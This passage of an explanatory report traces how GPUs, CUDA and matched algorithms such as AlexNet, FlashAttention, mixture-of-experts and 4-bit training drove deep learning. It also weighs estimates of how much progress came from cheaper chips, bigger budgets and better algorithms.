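The chips accepted only drawing commands, so the programmer had to express the multiplication as a drawing task. The programmer loaded the two tables of numbers as textures, with each number stored as the colour of a point, then had the chip draw a shape with one pixel for every entry in the result. For each pixel, the shader looked up a few numbers from the matching row and column, multiplied them and added the products. It output the sum, which was part of the answer, as the pixel's colour. If the shader could handle four products at a time, rows of 1,000 numbers took 250 rounds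 of drawing, each adding to the running totals.

Buck said in 3DTested's *Exclusive Interview* that moving a program to a GPU in those years took a PhD in computer graphics. Buck, Govindaraju and colleagues expected people taking even their introductory course, *GPGPU*, to have some experience writing shaders.

Buck's answer was Brook (2004), a programming language that hid the graphics commands from the programmer. The programmer described the data as "streams", collections of items that all needed the same work, and wrote the function to apply to them. Brook then translated the program into drawing commands. Programmers still had to fit their algorithms to the few ways the chips could read and write memory.

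### What CUDA changed

Buck started CUDA at Nvidia in 2005 with one other engineer. Nvidia announced it in 2006 and released it in 2007. People in many industries had told Buck that they did not want to learn a new language, even if it made their programs faster. CUDA therefore kept C and added very little, mainly a way to mark a function to run on the GPU and a way to call it. The GPU then runs thousands of copies of the function, called threads, each on a different piece of data.

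A shader could write only to its own pixel, whereas a CUDA thread can read and write anywhere in the card's memory. Threads can also work in groups that share a small, fast memory and wait for one another. On the GTX 280, a 2008 gaming card, this shared memory was about ten times as fast as the main memory (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009, *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*).

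Sharing helps a great deal with matrix multiplication. Suppose that 256 threads compute a 16-by-16 patch of the result. If each thread fetches its own row and column, the group fetches every number 16 times, whereas copying the numbers into shared memory first means fetching each one once. Most users never had to write such code, because when Nvidia began CUDA it also set up a team to write ready-made libraries.

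Nvidia put CUDA on its gaming cards as well as its special products for scientists, so a student could try it on a card bought for playing games. Buck's remarks suggest that Nvidia did this because the GPU was already in everyone's PC and its speed was growing much faster than that of ordinary processors. The GeForce 8 also had general processors already, because games needed them for shaders. Many people doubted the plan at the time, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, and AI was not the main market. The first users came from oil and gas, defence and scientific research.

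### The early experiments

Two of the earliest efforts to run neural networks on GPUs produced very different speedups. According to Schmidhuber's *2011* (2021), a web page about his own team's work, Oh and Jung (2004) ran a traditional neural network 20 times as fast on a GPU, and Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) ran a convolutional network, which slides small grids of parameters across an image, 4 times as fast. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) also put a two-layer network on a GPU. All three teams had to express their calculations as drawing commands.

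Raina and colleagues used CUDA to train much larger deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled data. Published examples had 1 to 4 million parameters, and the team wanted 100 million. A GTX 280 graphics card was 12 to 72 times as fast as a dual-core processor, with the largest gains on the largest networks. It cut the training time for a network of 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day. The team kept all the parameters in the card's memory during training, because copying numbers between the card and the PC could take longer than the arithmetic.

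Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, used the same model of card to test whether backpropagation alone could train a network with many layers. Many researchers thought that such networks first had to be trained on unlabelled data. The team, at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, suspected that they just needed more training. Their largest network, which had 12 million parameters and no convolutions, trained for 115 hours and misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, fewer than any published method. The card ran the training steps 40 times as fast as the PC's processor, which would have needed about six months.

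The paper concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. Its method weakens that conclusion a little, because it relied on an algorithmic idea from 2003. The program slightly distorted every training image before each pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. The paper credits this with preventing so large a network from merely memorising its examples. However, the distortions were useful here only because the graphics card could process so many images.

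A year later the group built a convolutional network, now called DanNet after its main programmer, Dan Cireşan. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, ran it on two GTX 480 and two GTX 580 cards. Each card was 10 to 60 times as fast as an ordinary processor, again with the largest gains on the largest networks. The speed also made the experiments more reliable by letting the researchers repeat them. On one set of images, they trained the same network 100 times from different random starting points, and the error rate ranged from 1.7% to 3.7%. At five passes through the data per run, all 100 runs would have taken about three days on four cards, or about two years on one ordinary processor.

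Ranzato, Monga and colleagues report in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2012) that Google's cat-finding network took three days to train on 1,000 machines. Huang writes in *Accelerating AI with GPUs* that a team from Stanford and Nvidia then found that 12 GPUs could match the 2,000 processors in those machines.

That makes one GPU equal to about 170 processors, well above the other measurements. Huang runs the company that sells the GPUs, and Dally and colleagues' count of 48 GPUs would make each equal to only about 40. The comparison also depends on more than chip speed, since a thousand machines lose time sending numbers to one another, a delay that a dozen GPUs in a few machines largely avoid.

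| Experiment | Network | Hardware and software | Speed-up over ordinary processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung, 2004 | Traditional | GPU, drawing commands | 20 |
| Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, 2005 | Two layers | GPU, drawing commands | "Relatively modest", according to Cireşan and colleagues |
| Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006 | Shallow convolutional | GPU, drawing commands | 4 |
| Raina and colleagues, 2009 | Deep belief network | GTX 280, CUDA | 12–72 |
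| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | Up to 12 million parameters, no convolutions | GTX 280, CUDA | 40 |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2011 (DanNet) | Deep convolutional | GTX 480 and 580, CUDA | 10–60 |
| Stanford and Nvidia | Google's cat detector | 12 GPUs | 12 GPUs matched 2,000 processors |

These factors are not directly comparable, because each depends on how well the team wrote its version for ordinary processors. Raina and colleagues tried two optimised libraries for the ordinary processor and reported results for the faster one, so their figures are more trustworthy than most.

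### AlexNet

The ImageNet contest gave researchers 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, far more than most earlier collections. A program could make five guesses for each test photograph, and it made an error if none was right. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, with eight layers and 60 million parameters. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that their error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

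The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks. One of them had an error rate of 18.2% on its own, eight points lower than the runner-up's. It trained for five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards, though some later accounts say two weeks. Five of the seven networks were of this type, and training them all on one pair of cards would have taken about four weeks. The other two first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million photographs.

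Each card had only 3 GB of memory. During training, that memory had to hold the parameters, the corrections to them, and every layer's outputs for a whole batch of images, because the backward pass needs those outputs. The network the team wanted was too big for one card, so they split each layer's kernels evenly between two.

If every layer had needed results from both cards, the cards would have spent much of their time exchanging them. The team therefore had kernels in the second, fourth and fifth layers take input only from their own card, while the third layer and the last three took input from both. This also saved arithmetic, since a kernel that reads half as many inputs needs half as many multiplications. The split network trained slightly faster than a network half as wide on a single card, and its error rate was 1.2 points lower.

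The split also affected what the network learned. In every run, the first-layer kernels on one card responded mostly to shapes regardless of colour, while those on the other responded mostly to colour.

Training large networks required better algorithms as well as faster cards. Krizhevsky and colleagues replaced the smooth curve that earlier networks used to compute each neuron's output with a simpler rule, which passes on the input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. A small test network using this rule reached a given error rate in a sixth as many training steps. The team wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without this change. They gave up some of the gain to use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Dropout roughly doubled the number of steps but kept the network from memorising its training images.

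### What the same run would have cost in 2002, and costs now

Based on the layer sizes in the paper, the forward pass takes about 720 million multiplications and as many additions per image, or 1.45 × 10⁹ FLOP. The backward pass takes twice as much, for a total of 4.35 × 10⁹ FLOP per image. Training made 90 passes through 1.2 million images, which took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The two cards had a combined peak speed of about 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so they ran at roughly 30% of peak.

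Finishing in five and a half days takes 10¹² FLOP/s without a break. An ordinary processor of 2004 had a peak speed of 8 billion FLOP/s, so at 30% of peak the job would have needed about 400 of them. Compute per dollar for such processors was growing tenfold every five years, so at the same price each, the job would have needed about 1,000 in 2002. At an assumed $1,000 per PC, that is $1 million of equipment. If a machine lasts three years, a run of five and a half days uses up half a percent of its price:

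| Year | Hardware | Training time | Price of hardware | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1,000 PCs | 5.5 days | $1 million | $5,000 |
| 2012 | One PC with two GTX 580s | 5.5 days | $2,000 | $10 |
| 2026 | One rented H100 | 26 minutes | – | $2 |

Costs are in each year's dollars, and the first two exclude electricity. The 2002 figure is probably too low, because 1,000 PCs would have spent much of their time exchanging data. The 2026 figure is based on November's median rental price of $5.45 an hour for the newest GPUs, and on the assumption that such a small network could also reach 30% of an H100's peak.

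Between 2002 and 2012, the cost fell about 500-fold. Compute per dollar grew only about 40-fold in those ten years, based on the growth rates measured for CPUs up to 2005 and for GPUs after that. The remaining factor of about 12 is roughly what a researcher gained by switching from CPUs to GPUs, and it is close to the GeForce 6's 13.5-fold advantage in peak speed in 2004.

In 2002, a large company could have afforded $5,000 for a run, or even the $1 million of equipment. But it would have had nothing to train on, since the ImageNet team did not present its dataset until 2009, and it would also have had to pay for failed attempts. By 2012, a student could own the hardware and leave it running for months.

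### Who was first?

In the usual account, AlexNet started the boom in neural networks. *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) treats it as the first deep convolutional network, and Peddie (2026), in *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing*, writes that researchers understood at the ImageNet contest that neural networks had won. AlexNet's creators give a similar account in a prologue added when *Communications of the ACM* reprinted their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They recall that a leading vision conference had once rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks. They credit AlexNet with triggering "an overdue paradigm shift", but say that the essential missing ingredient was the ImageNet collection.

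Schmidhuber, who led the Swiss group, argues that the breakthrough came before AlexNet. The 2010 network showed that deep networks could learn without first being trained on unlabelled data. DanNet then won four contests in a row before AlexNet's victory: Chinese handwriting and traffic signs in 2011, and two on medical and biological images in 2012. In the traffic-sign contest, DanNet misread 0.56% of the signs, compared with 1.16% for people and 1.69% for the next best program. Schmidhuber says that AlexNet was similar to DanNet. He says that its simpler neurons and dropout had precursors from 1969 and 1990, which the AlexNet paper did not cite, and that neither was needed to win contests. On this view, the breakthrough came from making known methods run fast on GPUs.

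The dates support Schmidhuber, and so does the AlexNet paper, which cites two of his group's papers and calls its own split design "somewhat similar" to one of theirs. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber also trained DanNet on a large dataset of about 939,000 images of 3,755 Chinese characters. It had nearly as many images as the ImageNet contest and more categories. But each image was only 48 pixels square and showed a single character on a plain background, whereas ImageNet's images were ordinary photographs.

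DanNet was not the first convolutional network on a GPU either. *Machine Learning FAQ* lists three earlier ones, from 2006, 2009 and 2010, though their programs were less flexible. The claim that speed was all that mattered is also too strong. Cutting the number of training steps sixfold helped about as much as five years of progress in GPUs at the rate of the time, and Krizhevsky and colleagues found that their network overfitted badly without dropout.

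DanNet has the better claim to being first, but AlexNet had more influence on the field. Most vision researchers switched to neural networks within a year or two of AlexNet's ImageNet result, which they had not done after the traffic-sign contest. Who came first matters less for understanding the role of hardware than the fact that both groups succeeded within two years of each other, using the same model of gaming card. Convolutional networks and backpropagation were decades old by then, but affordable cards that could train large networks in days were new.

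## How do chips and algorithms shape each other?

Chips shape algorithms by making some calculations much cheaper than others. GPUs multiply large tables of numbers very fast, but they lose most of that speed when each step has to wait for the one before, or for data to arrive from memory. This is one reason the transformer replaced the LSTM as the standard network for text. Algorithms shape chips because chipmakers design for the programs their customers run. Since 2015, Google and Nvidia have built circuits that do little except matrix multiplication, and the shortest numbers that AI chips can multiply at full speed have gone from 32 bits to 4.

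### Why an LSTM leaves a GPU partly idle

An LSTM reads a text one token at a time. At each step it takes two lists of numbers, one for the current token and one that is its output from the previous step. It multiplies each list by four tables of parameters, and the results determine how much of its memory it keeps, how much it overwrites and what it outputs. Because each step needs the previous step's output, the computer can't start on the tenth token until it has finished the ninth.

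A GPU can still work on many texts at once, but this often doesn't keep all its processors busy. Appleyard, Kočiský and Blunsom (2016), in *Optimizing Performance of Recurrent Neural Networks on GPUs*, timed an LSTM with lists of 512 numbers on a batch of 64 texts. Combining the four multiplications by the previous output gives a result table of 64 rows and 2,048 columns. The software splits this table into 16 patches and gives each to one processor. The GPU had 24 processors, so at least eight were idle.

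A simple version of the program ran at less than 10% of the chip's peak speed. The team made it 11 times as fast by running the multiplications for the current token alongside those for the previous output, merging small operations to reduce trips to main memory, and starting the second layer on early tokens while the first layer processed later ones. Based on about 270 million FLOP per step of a layer, the tuned forward pass ran at about two-thirds of peak.

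An LSTM can therefore use a GPU well, but only after expert tuning, and many LSTM programs did not use it well. Zhu, Akrout and colleagues (2018), in *TBD*, measured how eight kinds of network used GPUs during training. With large batches, most kept the GPU busy about 95% of the time. The LSTM translation programs fell well short of this even with the largest batches that fitted in the card's memory. A transformer that also did translation did not fall short, so the cause was the type of network, not the task. Several networks left more capacity unused on a faster card with about twice as many processors.

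### Why a transformer keeps it busy

During training, the computer has the whole text, so a transformer layer can process all its positions together. With 64 texts of 1,000 tokens each, a matrix multiplication has 64,000 input rows instead of 64. If the parameter table is the same size as in the LSTM example, the result divides into 16,000 patches, which the processors can fill in any order. The LSTM has to fill the same number in 1,000 successive rounds of 16.

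Tokens still have to influence one another, which they do in a transformer through attention. For each token, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies every query by every key to get a score for each pair of tokens. It then turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values. Both the scoring and the averaging are matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly. But *N* tokens have *N*² scores, so doubling the length of a text quadruples this part of the work. An LSTM's work only doubles, so the transformer does more arithmetic on long texts.

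Much of this advantage disappears when a trained transformer writes text, because each new token depends on the last. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, explains that attention then multiplies tables of numbers by single lists, and memory speed becomes the main limit.

### FlashAttention: more arithmetic in less time

Attention can also be slow in training because it produces so many scores. Standard programs wrote the table of scores to the GPU's main memory, read it back to turn it into weights, wrote out the weights and read them again to average the values. In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) avoided these transfers by using the small, fast memories beside the processors. Each of these memories holds only 192 kilobytes on Nvidia's A100. A table of scores for 1,024 tokens takes about 2 megabytes at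 16 bits per number, so it doesn't fit in one all at once.

FlashAttention therefore works on small blocks of queries, keys and values, and never writes out the full table. Each weight is e^score divided by the total of e^score over all the tokens, and the program can't finish computing that total until it reaches the last block. So it keeps a running total, measured relative to the largest score so far, and corrects it when a larger score appears.

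If the first block has scores of 2 and 1, the total relative to the largest score is e⁰ + e⁻¹, or 1.37. The next block has a score of 4, so the program multiplies the old total by e^(2−4), which gives 0.185, and adds e⁰ for the new score. The result, 1.185, is the same as if it had processed all three scores at once. The program applies the same correction to the partly finished average of the values. For the backward pass, it recalculates the scores because that is quicker than fetching them.

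Dao and colleagues measured one forward and backward pass of attention in the language model GPT-2 on an A100:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion FLOP) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Data moved to and from main memory (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but ran 5.7 times as fast. Standard attention moved 40.3 GB of data, which takes at least 20 milliseconds at the A100's memory speed, so cutting arithmetic alone could not have produced this speedup. Other researchers had tried to cut arithmetic by approximating attention, but many of their methods ran no faster than the standard one. The gain for whole models was smaller. GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with a popular software package, and BERT trained 15% faster than the existing speed record.

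FlashAttention is a small step backwards if we measure algorithmic efficiency in FLOP. Its value also depends on the chip. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell generation doubled the speed of matrix multiplication, but the circuits for exponentials and the on-chip memory improved less and became the new bottleneck. The fourth version of FlashAttention therefore approximates exponentials with polynomials instead of relying on those circuits.

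### A model designed around restricted chips

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 that Nvidia altered to comply with US export rules. The links between H800s in the same machine carry 400 GB a second, compared with 900 for the H100, so the team designed the model to send less data.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and each token goes through only eight of them plus one more that all tokens share. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. Training takes about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. But the experts sit on different GPUs, so the GPUs have to send token data to each other.

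Data moves at about 160 GB a second between GPUs in one machine but only about 40 GB a second between machines. If a token's eight experts are in eight machines, the token has to cross the slow links eight times. The team put one group of experts in each machine and restricted each token to experts in at most four machines. Each of those machines receives one copy of the token and passes it on over its faster internal links, which halves the slow traffic in the worst case. The restriction means that a token can't always go to the eight experts that score highest for it. AlexNet's designers had made a similar compromise with their two gaming cards.

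The team also avoided splitting single multiplications across GPUs during training, and overlapped calculation with communication. They used 8-bit numbers for most of the multiplications, after tests on two smaller models showed an accuracy loss of less than 0.25%.

These measures only partly made up for the slow links. During training, up to 20 of each GPU's processors handled communication. Zhao and colleagues also calculate that the network between machines would limit such a model to writing 67 tokens a second for each user, even if the arithmetic added no time to the communication. With the much faster links in Nvidia's GB200 systems, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200.

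The same paper recommends changes to chipmakers. The H800 dropped too many digits when it added up 8-bit products, so the team wanted chips that add more precisely. They also wanted separate circuits to handle communication, and matrix circuits that could rescale small blocks of numbers while multiplying them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips could already do this rescaling.

### Circuits for one operation

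Google's first TPU was an early example of a chip designed for neural networks. It had a 256-by-256 grid of multipliers for 8-bit integers. The parameters stayed in the grid while the inputs flowed through it. Each multiplier added its product to a running sum and passed its input to the next multiplier, so the chip fetched each input once and used it 256 times. It could only run networks that had already been trained.

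Nvidia kept its general processors and added matrix circuits, called tensor cores, in 2017. These save energy mainly by spreading overhead, the energy used to fetch and decode each instruction, across more arithmetic. According to slides that Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, showed at the machine-learning conference MLSys in 2021, an instruction for one 16-bit multiplication and addition uses 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for the arithmetic and 30 picojoules, or 2,000% as much, for overhead. A tensor-core instruction, which multiplies two small tables of numbers, uses 110 picojoules for the arithmetic and 24 picojoules, or 22% as much, for overhead. The overhead per instruction is about the same, but each tensor-core instruction does dozens of multiplications.

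### Why neural networks can use coarse numbers

Shorter numbers take less time to move and need smaller circuits. Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so halving the number of digits in both cuts the work to a quarter.

Most scientific programs need more precision than this, but neural networks usually don't. Each output is a sum of many products, often thousands, and if rounding pushes some up and others down, much of the error cancels. Training is also already noisy, because each batch of text produces slightly different corrections, and a little more randomness hardly changes their average direction. Rounding does serious damage when the errors tend to go in the same direction, because they then add up.

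Rounding can erase very small corrections to a parameter. If a parameter is 3 and the next value the format allows is 4, adding 0.001 leaves it at 3 every time. Training programs therefore keep a master copy of each parameter, usually in 32 bits, and make a rounded copy for the multiplications.

Chips have tended to support each shorter number format before researchers knew how to train large models with it. Nvidia's software supported 8-bit training for some time before DeepSeek-V3 became the first large open model to use it, according to Zhao and colleagues. Blackwell chips then added 4-bit multiplication, which is four times as fast as 16-bit on the GB200 and six times as fast on the GB300.

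### Training with 4 bits

The 4-bit format on these chips has only 15 values: zero, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To cover a wider range, numbers share scale factors. In Nvidia's version, NVFP4, each block of 16 numbers is divided by its own factor, chosen so that the largest becomes 6. If the largest is 0.03, the factor is 0.005. A value of 0.012 in the same block then becomes 2.4, which the chip stores as 2 and reads back as 0.010. But an unusually large number in a block can make smaller ones round to zero. If the block also contains 0.3, the factor rises to 0.05, and 0.012 becomes 0.24, which the chip stores as zero.

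*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by Nvidia, describes several remedies. Before some multiplications, the program mixes the numbers in each block by adding and subtracting them, which spreads a large value over the whole block. It mixes both of the tables being multiplied so that the effect cancels in the product. It also rounds corrections at random, so that 2.4 has a 60% chance of becoming 2 and a 40% chance of becoming 3, which averages out to 2.4. About 15% of the layers, mostly near the end of the network, stay in 16 bits. A 12-billion-parameter model that Nvidia trained this way on 10 trillion tokens scored 62.58% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, compared with 62.62% for the same model trained in 8 bits, though it did about three points worse on coding.

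Nvidia has since used the method for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which has 120 billion parameters, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which has 550 billion. To compare 4-bit with 16-bit training on Ultra, it took copies of the model at three points in training, trained each for another 74 billion tokens in 16 bits, and compared the loss, a measure of prediction error. This probably gives a slightly smaller gap than a full 16-bit run would have shown, because each copy had already been trained on trillions of tokens in 4 bits.

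There is less independent evidence. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at AMD, Nvidia's rival, trained a 20-billion-parameter model with a similar 4-bit format. They found that some parameters kept flipping between two neighbouring values while their master copies barely changed. Resetting these copies cut the extra training steps needed to reach a target loss from 20% to 5%. The team simulated 4-bit arithmetic on older chips, so they measured accuracy but not speed.

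| Source | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens | Increase in loss | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 | 10 trillion | Under 1% for most of training, just over 1.5% at the end | 8-bit twin |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% | Short 16-bit continuations |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 | About 2 billion | 0.2% | 16-bit twin |

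The small gap in the AMD experiment is weak evidence about long runs. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several 4-bit methods on up to a trillion tokens and found that their ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion. Methods that looked better at first often ended up worse. An 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in 4 bits trained normally for 300 billion tokens and then broke down. When the last 15% of layers were kept in 16 bits, the best method's final loss was less than 1.2% above that of the same model trained in 16 bits.

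Those 16-bit layers also limit the speed-up. If they account for 15% of the multiplication time and the rest runs four times as fast, the total time falls to 0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 4, or 36% of the original. Multiplication is then 2.8 times as fast overall instead of four times. Attention also stays in higher precision, which reduces the speed-up further.

Not every developer has made the switch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rounding the experts' parameters to 4 bits in the last phase of training, then converting them back to 8 bits for the calculations that update the model. This prepares the model to run in 4 bits. Results at that precision are mostly good but uneven. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of one model both solved 52.2% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, but on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench the 4-bit version scored 22.1%,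 compared with 24.4% for the 16-bit version.

### A thousandfold gain per chip

Dally has estimated how much each of these changes contributed. In a 2023 talk whose slides carry the name of NVIDIA (2023), he compared the K20X of 2012, which did about 4 trillion operations a second, with the H100, which does 4,000 trillion. He divided the thousandfold gain into four factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor | What changed |
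|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32-bit numbers gave way to 16-bit and 8-bit ones |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | One instruction multiplies whole small tables |
| Manufacturing | 2.5 | Four generations of smaller transistors |
| Sparsity | 2 | The chip skips zeros that occur in a regular pattern |

Dally works for the company that sells the chips, and his figures are peak speeds per chip, not per dollar. Without sparsity, the gain is 500-fold. If launch prices rose 23% a year, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs, they rose about eightfold in ten years. The gain per dollar would then be roughly 125-fold, or 60-fold without sparsity, before adjusting for inflation.

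The factor of 2.5 also understates what smaller transistors contributed. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors, compared with about 7 billion in the K20X, and some of the additional transistors went into the matrix circuits that Dally counts under instructions. Even so, the other three factors multiply to 400, and they bring little benefit to programs that need precise numbers or do few matrix multiplications.

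### The hardware lottery

Such specialised chips put other approaches to AI at a disadvantage. Sara Hooker (2020), then a researcher at Google, introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. A lack of suitable hardware held back neural networks for decades, until GPUs made them practical. Hooker argued that specialised chips make it increasingly costly to try something different.

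Her modern example is the capsule network. Each neuron in an ordinary image network outputs one number, while a capsule outputs a list of numbers that can describe whether an object is present, its position and its angle. Capsules for parts, such as an eye or a nose, each predict where the whole face should be, and the network gives more weight to the predictions that agree. This takes many small multiplications and several rounds of comparison, which GPUs do slowly. *Learning with Capsules* (2022) also attributes the slowness to software, because the standard packages run a few popular operations very fast and most others far more slowly than the chip would allow.

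Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have beaten ordinary ones on a chip designed for them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), an essay that largely accepts Hooker's argument, concedes that the hardware lottery does not prove that the alternatives to the transformer were better. It instead stresses a feedback loop in which a network that is cheap to train attracts more experiments, tools and investment, and these improve it further.

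Chipmakers can follow a method only after it has succeeded on existing chips, which limits the usual reply that hardware follows whatever works. Nvidia announced its tensor cores in May 2017, a month before Google researchers published the transformer, so the transformer's early success came on hardware designed for older networks. Dally supports the usual reply in NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law*, where he says of the growth in AI models that "we feel we have to provide for this demand". The H100 includes a "Transformer Engine" that switches between 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, and Hooker accepts that hardware is catching up with research.

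The LSTM's history gives some support to each side. Its poor fit with GPUs clearly hurt it, but engineers did not neglect it. Nvidia added the tuned version by Appleyard and colleagues to its standard library, and others designed special chips for it, such as the one in *SHARP* (2019). Transformers also seem to need less training compute than LSTMs at large scale, even when it is measured in FLOP instead of hours, so speed on GPUs can't fully explain their success.

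*FastOmniTMAE* (2026) tests a design that fits GPUs badly, the Tsetlin machine, which learns logical rules and relies on operations such as AND, OR and NOT instead of multiplication. Tsetlin machines ran efficiently on ordinary processors, but on an Nvidia DGX H100 system their speed was limited compared with neural networks, because most of the chip's circuits do multiplications and sat idle. The paper calls for dedicated hardware. Its results show how much a poor fit can slow a method, but not that Tsetlin machines would match neural networks on chips that suited them. A method that can use only 5% of a GPU's peak speed must do the same job with an eighth of the arithmetic to be as fast as a transformer that uses 40%.

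Researchers can sometimes overcome the handicap by adapting an idea to suit the chip. Mamba layers carry a memory from token to token, as an LSTM does, but they update it by a simpler rule that a GPU can calculate for many tokens at once. Agrusa and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model has 24 Mamba layers and only four attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* also mixes the two and writes text 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast as three other large open models of similar accuracy. Some of that speed advantage comes from other features, such as predicting several tokens at a time, but the Mamba layers help because their memory does not grow as the text gets longer.

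## How much of AI progress came from cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms?

Since about 2010, larger budgets and better algorithms have each accounted for a little over two-fifths of the growth in effective compute, and cheaper chips for about an eighth. Before 2010, budgets hardly grew, and cheaper computers accounted for nearly all the growth in training compute. The recent shares are rough, mainly because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. They also can't show what would have happened if chips had stayed expensive.

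### Rerunning an old task with new methods

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of performance and find how much training compute successive methods need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown set the level at 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet with five guesses per photograph, which AlexNet scored when they retrained it. They then trained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the compute each one used to reach that level.

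AlexNet took 90 passes through the images. EfficientNet, a 2019 design, took about four, or 22 times fewer, and each pass needed half as much arithmetic, so it needed a 44th of the compute. Over those seven years, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 16 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

The 44-fold figure depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 passes through its training data, and if its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets how much the later networks change their parameters at each step. This often made those networks look two to four times as efficient, with little effect on their final accuracy. Progress also differed between tasks. In translation, the 2017 transformer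 matched a 2014 system with 1/61 of the compute.

This method can measure progress only after some system has reached the target accuracy. It therefore leaves out the improvement AlexNet itself made, although scaling up the methods of 2011 to the same accuracy might have taken vastly more compute. For this reason, Hernandez and Brown think they underestimated progress.

### Inferring progress from published results

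Retraining hundreds of language models would be very expensive. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead gathered the published test results of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula to them:

prediction error = *A* ÷ (effective parameters)^α + *B* ÷ (effective data)^β

Effective parameters are the model's actual parameters multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication, and effective data are defined the same way. If newer models do better than older ones of the same size trained on the same amount of text, the fit attributes the difference to better methods.

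Training compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add together. If better methods double effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute doubles every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress had a doubling time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), or close to threefold growth a year. Extended over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, their estimates imply a 22,000-fold gain, but they call this extrapolation naive, and their data don't show a gain of even 10,000-fold. They also count better training text as algorithmic progress, because their data don't allow them to separate it from better use of the same text.

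Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If developers with better algorithms use less data, the models trained on the most data will tend to have weaker algorithms, so extra data will seem to help less than it does. Fitting a statistical model to these results would then overstate how much better algorithms reduced errors over time.

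The estimated rate of progress is the effect of one more year divided by the effect of more data, so underestimating the effect of data inflates the rate. The exponent for data, β, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the methods stay the same. It is about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit, which suggests that their rate is some nine times too high. Dividing the exponential rate by nine would reduce threefold annual growth to about 13% a year, since 3^(1/9) is about 1.13.

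Whitfill presents this as a first pass and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. The bias could also go the other way if the developers with the best methods also collect the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year looked like 93% in one case and 16.5% in the other.

A rate as low as 13% a year is hard to reconcile with experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested important innovations separately and extrapolated from the results to a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. That total is still less than a sixth of 22,000-fold.

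### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Measuring the effect of compute within a family of models that a developer trained by the same recipe can reduce the bias. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, the score rose by an average of 0.168 for each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of training compute.

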